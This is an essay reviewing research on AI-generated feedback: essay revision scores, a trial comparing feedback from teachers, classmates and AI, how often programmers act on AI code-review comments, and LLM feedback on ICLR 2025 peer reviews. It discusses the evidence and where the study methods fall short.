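| Headline | Content | +0.022 (could be chance) |
| Spelling and punctuation | Language | +0.068 |
| Choice of words | Language | +0.056 |
| Expression and sentence structure | Language | +0.045 |
| Style | Language | +0.044 |

These figures suggest that students fix more than punctuation. Content improved about as much as language, and conclusions improved most. But a thin conclusion is one of the easiest content faults to fix, since a student can add a closing paragraph without changing the argument. The logic of the argument or plot improved only as much as word choice.

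The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the feedback. Some students may have had help from a teacher or noticed their own mistakes on a second reading. Those who resubmitted were also a small and probably keen minority. The weakest first drafts gained the most (0.39 points), while the strongest fell slightly, and Bühler and colleagues conclude that the feedback particularly benefits weaker drafts. But even without feedback, unusually low first scores tend to rise the second time and unusually high ones tend to fall.

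Using an LLM as the scorer raises other doubts. In an earlier test, o1's scores were closest to teachers' scores on language, so the content figures are probably less reliable. LLM judges also tend to score LLM-written text higher, which could have inflated the gains if students adopted the tool's wording.

The tool did not record who its users were, so the researchers treated two submissions as drafts of the same essay if their wording was similar enough. A student who dropped the argument and started again could look like two students who had each submitted once, so the study may have missed the most substantial revisions.

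### Comparisons with teachers, classmates and no feedback

Controlled trials suggest that AI feedback helps a little. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which 200 German high-school students revised an essay in English with AI feedback and 250 others revised without it. According to Bühler and colleagues, the revisions made with AI feedback were better by 0.19 standard deviations. They also summarise a trial with 1,102 university students in Hong Kong that found a somewhat larger benefit (r = .21). Both figures measure overall quality, so they don't show whether students improved their arguments or just their wording.

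Many students don't revise at all. Bühler and colleagues cite a study in which 14,236 secondary students got feedback from GPT-4 and a prompt to revise, and 48% changed nothing. In a smaller study of automated feedback, 20% of 937 students changed nothing, 47% revised without improving, and about a third improved their work.

Another trial they summarise comes closer to separating substance from presentation. In it, 269 trainee teachers did a diagnostic reasoning task and received either GPT-4's feedback on their own answers or fixed feedback that experts had written in advance. The trainees who received GPT-4's feedback wrote longer and better justifications, but their decisions were not detectably more accurate.

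The clearest comparison of feedback sources is Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues' *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, an experiment with 90 students at the University of Zurich. Each student wrote an assignment about evaluating a fictitious school and was then randomly assigned feedback from a teacher, a classmate or a GPT-4 system that had the course materials. All three used the same criteria and template, and the students didn't know which source their feedback came from. Four coders scored the original and revised assignments.

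After adjustment for first-draft quality, students with teacher feedback scored 3.04 out of 4 for argumentation and students with AI feedback scored 2.59, a large difference (0.82 standard deviations) that supports the common complaint. But the AI group also did worse than both other groups on formal quality (referencing, typos and word limits), where we would expect AI feedback to help if the complaint were right. There was no detectable difference between the groups in revised content, but with about 30 students in each, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

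However, the students rated the AI feedback 8.5 out of 10 for fairness and the teachers' feedback 6.7, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured the source that helped their arguments less. Most students had finished revising before they gave these ratings. Perhaps the teachers had asked for more work, and the students resented it a little.

Schools can combine AI and human feedback. In a comparison described in the University of Michigan's *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential*, teaching assistants edited feedback drafted by an AI system. They agreed with about 88% of its judgements and changed the rest. The edited feedback did better on every measure than feedback from people working alone, and it covered more of the marking criteria.

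### Writing without the tool a day later

A writer can improve a second draft by accepting corrections without learning anything. To test for learning, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, randomly assigned people to practise writing with or without an AI tool and tested their writing one day later. Those who had practised with AI improved more, although they had put in less effort. In another experiment, practising with AI improved writing skill more than personal feedback from experienced human editors did.

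This is encouraging evidence against the fear that AI help makes people worse writers, but it is weaker evidence about criticism. In a third experiment, some people only saw an AI-written cover letter, and the results suggest that AI may teach by example. A good example can show someone how to write a clear cover letter, but it's less obvious that it would teach them to notice a weak argument in their own work. A day is also a short time for judging the effect on people's writing.

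### Which code comments lead to changes

GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, lets projects run AI tools automatically on pull requests. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 22,000 comments from such tools. For the four most popular tools, they used LLMs to judge whether each English comment made a specific suggestion and whether the programmer then changed the code accordingly. They did the same for human comments in the same projects over the same period.

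| Who commented | No specific suggestion | Specific, but no clear change followed | Led to at least part of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 40.4% | 55.4% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | 19.7% | 79.4% | 0.9% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | 22.9% | 57.9% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 5.9% | 87.6% | 6.5% |
| Human reviewers | 19.6% | 20.5% | 60.0% |

Vagueness explains little of the gap between human and AI comments. Comments from ai-codereviewer, the tool with the fewest vague comments, led to a change only 6.5% of the time. Among comments with a specific suggestion, programmers acted on about 79% of those from humans and 9% of those from AI.

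Programmers acted more often on AI comments that contained a lot of code. When code made up more than about half of the comment, 23% of the specific suggestions led to a change, compared with 4% when the comment contained no code. A programmer can paste in a finished correction in seconds, so this fits the idea that people accept what is easy to accept. A criticism of a program's whole design can rarely come with a finished correction. But programmers also acted relatively often on comments about error handling and about several processes interfering with one another, which suggests they weren't interested only in polish.

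The least experienced contributors acted on 16% of the specific AI suggestions and the most experienced on about 3%. Experts may have ignored good advice, or they may have been right to reject the suggestions. Sun and colleagues found 50 replies to comments that hadn't led to a change, and in 64% of these the programmer defended the existing code.

People sometimes rejected a suggestion but later accepted a revised version. In one case, an AI tool suggested a test to check that thinning out a set of measurements preserved the exact first and last times. An experienced developer objected that rounding would make the test fail. The tool then proposed a version that allowed small differences, and the developer adopted it.

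With ChatGPT-CodeReview, programmers acted on 5.5% of the specific suggestions from GPT-3.5 and 16.4% of those from GPT-4. These low rates are out of date because they come from older models. Programmers changed their code after roughly half of the comments from OpenAI's later Codex reviewer, which comments more selectively.

### A changed line may leave the problem in place

Even a rate of 100% wouldn't prove that programmers had fixed the faults. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that reads a quantity and should reject zero and negative numbers. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the programmer then makes four changes.

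| Change | Has the commented line changed? | Does it now reject −3? | Is the whole problem fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The programmer reformats the code. | Yes | No | No |
| 2. A new check rejects negative numbers but not zero. | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. A separate function checks for both. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. An edit to that separate function lets zero through again. | Yes | Yes | No |

A rule that treats any changed line as a repair can count a problem as fixed when it remains. Alenezi tested a rule like this on 441 review comments with invented histories of later changes. In 73% of the cases where the problem remained, the rule marked it as resolved. That figure depends on how many cosmetic edits and partial fixes Alenezi put into the histories, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in real projects. It does give a reason to check reports that programmers "resolved" most of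 an AI reviewer's comments, such as the 73.8% reported at the manufacturer Beko.

Running the code is a better check, but the tests have to cover more than the reviewer's example. The last three versions would all have passed a test that used only −3. In 7% of Alenezi's cases, two independently written sets of tests disagreed about whether a problem remained, mostly because the comment didn't make clear what the programmer should do. An essay comment like "Develop this idea further" must leave even more room for disagreement.

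The GitHub study used a better method than the changed-line rule, because its LLM compared the content of each change with the comment. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the LLM's verdicts about 92% of the time. But the study looked for changes only in the file the comment was about. A programmer who responded to a comment on `late_fee` by correcting the library's nightly email script would count as having ignored the comment. The method could therefore miss repairs to faults that span several files.

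### Referees who got feedback on their reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on nearly 45,000 reviews at the ICLR 2025 conference. About half were eligible for comments from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and referees could use or ignore these comments before the submitted paper's authors saw the review. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Its designers didn't want it to suggest new criticisms of the paper.

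Of the referees who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. An LLM estimated that 89% of those who revised had adopted at least one suggestion. Their reviews grew by an average of 80 words.

The reviews also seem to have become more specific. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. But all the pairs came from referees who adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so they don't represent everyone who got feedback. The revised versions also tended to be longer, which may have helped them, as padding helped reviews in the NeurIPS trial.

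Two referees made their comments easier to answer after AI feedback, but only the first added knowledge of the field. The first had objected that some theorems needed a strong assumption, without explaining why that was a problem. After the feedback, the referee cited earlier work that didn't need the assumption. The second had complained that a paper tested its method on too few kinds of task. The AI system suggested two sample questions for the authors, and the referee added them word for word.

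Referees adopted suggestions on theory and experiments (18%) about as often as those on figures and formatting (14%), and the difference could be chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people prefer easy fixes, because even when a suggestion was about a proof, the referee only had to explain a criticism better. The paper's authors would have to do the harder work on the proof itself.

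The conference accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the papers with none, not a significant difference. Referees' scores didn't change detectably on average either. A clearer explanation of a sound judgement shouldn't change the decision, so this isn't necessarily a failure. Authors' replies were about 6% longer when the referee had been in the feedback group. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement, but it doesn't show that the papers improved.

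### What minor comments cost

Authors and committee members at AAAI-26 complained that AI reviews made too much of minor issues. The most obvious problem is the time it takes to read such comments. On GitHub, programmers using ChatGPT-CodeReview got about 24 comments for every one that led to a change, compared with fewer than two from human reviewers. If each comment takes a minute to read, that is 24 minutes per change instead of less than two. Not all the ignored comments were minor, but programmers had to read them to find out.

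Long lists of comments may also make people less willing to act on any of them. At ICLR, referees who revised their reviews adopted a larger share of the suggestions when they had received fewer. This part of the experiment wasn't randomised, so the referees with short lists may have differed in other ways. On GitHub, programmers acted more often on comments they had asked for than on automatic ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that too many automatic comments discourage people, though someone who asks for a review is probably more interested in it to begin with.

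Thakkar and colleagues tried to limit this problem in advance. One of the LLMs in their system removed suggestions that were too superficial or nitpicky, and 2,692 of the selected reviews got no feedback because they were already well written. They didn't compare this system with one that kept the nitpicks, so the effect of removing them on revision is unknown.

People can also mistake a long list of comments for a thorough check, which may be why the developers in Rosalia Tufano and colleagues' experiment seldom looked beyond the code that the AI review mentioned. Similarly, after correcting "affect", the pupil number and thirty other details, the town official may feel that the school-water memo has been properly checked and send it out without a comparison to schools that have no filters.
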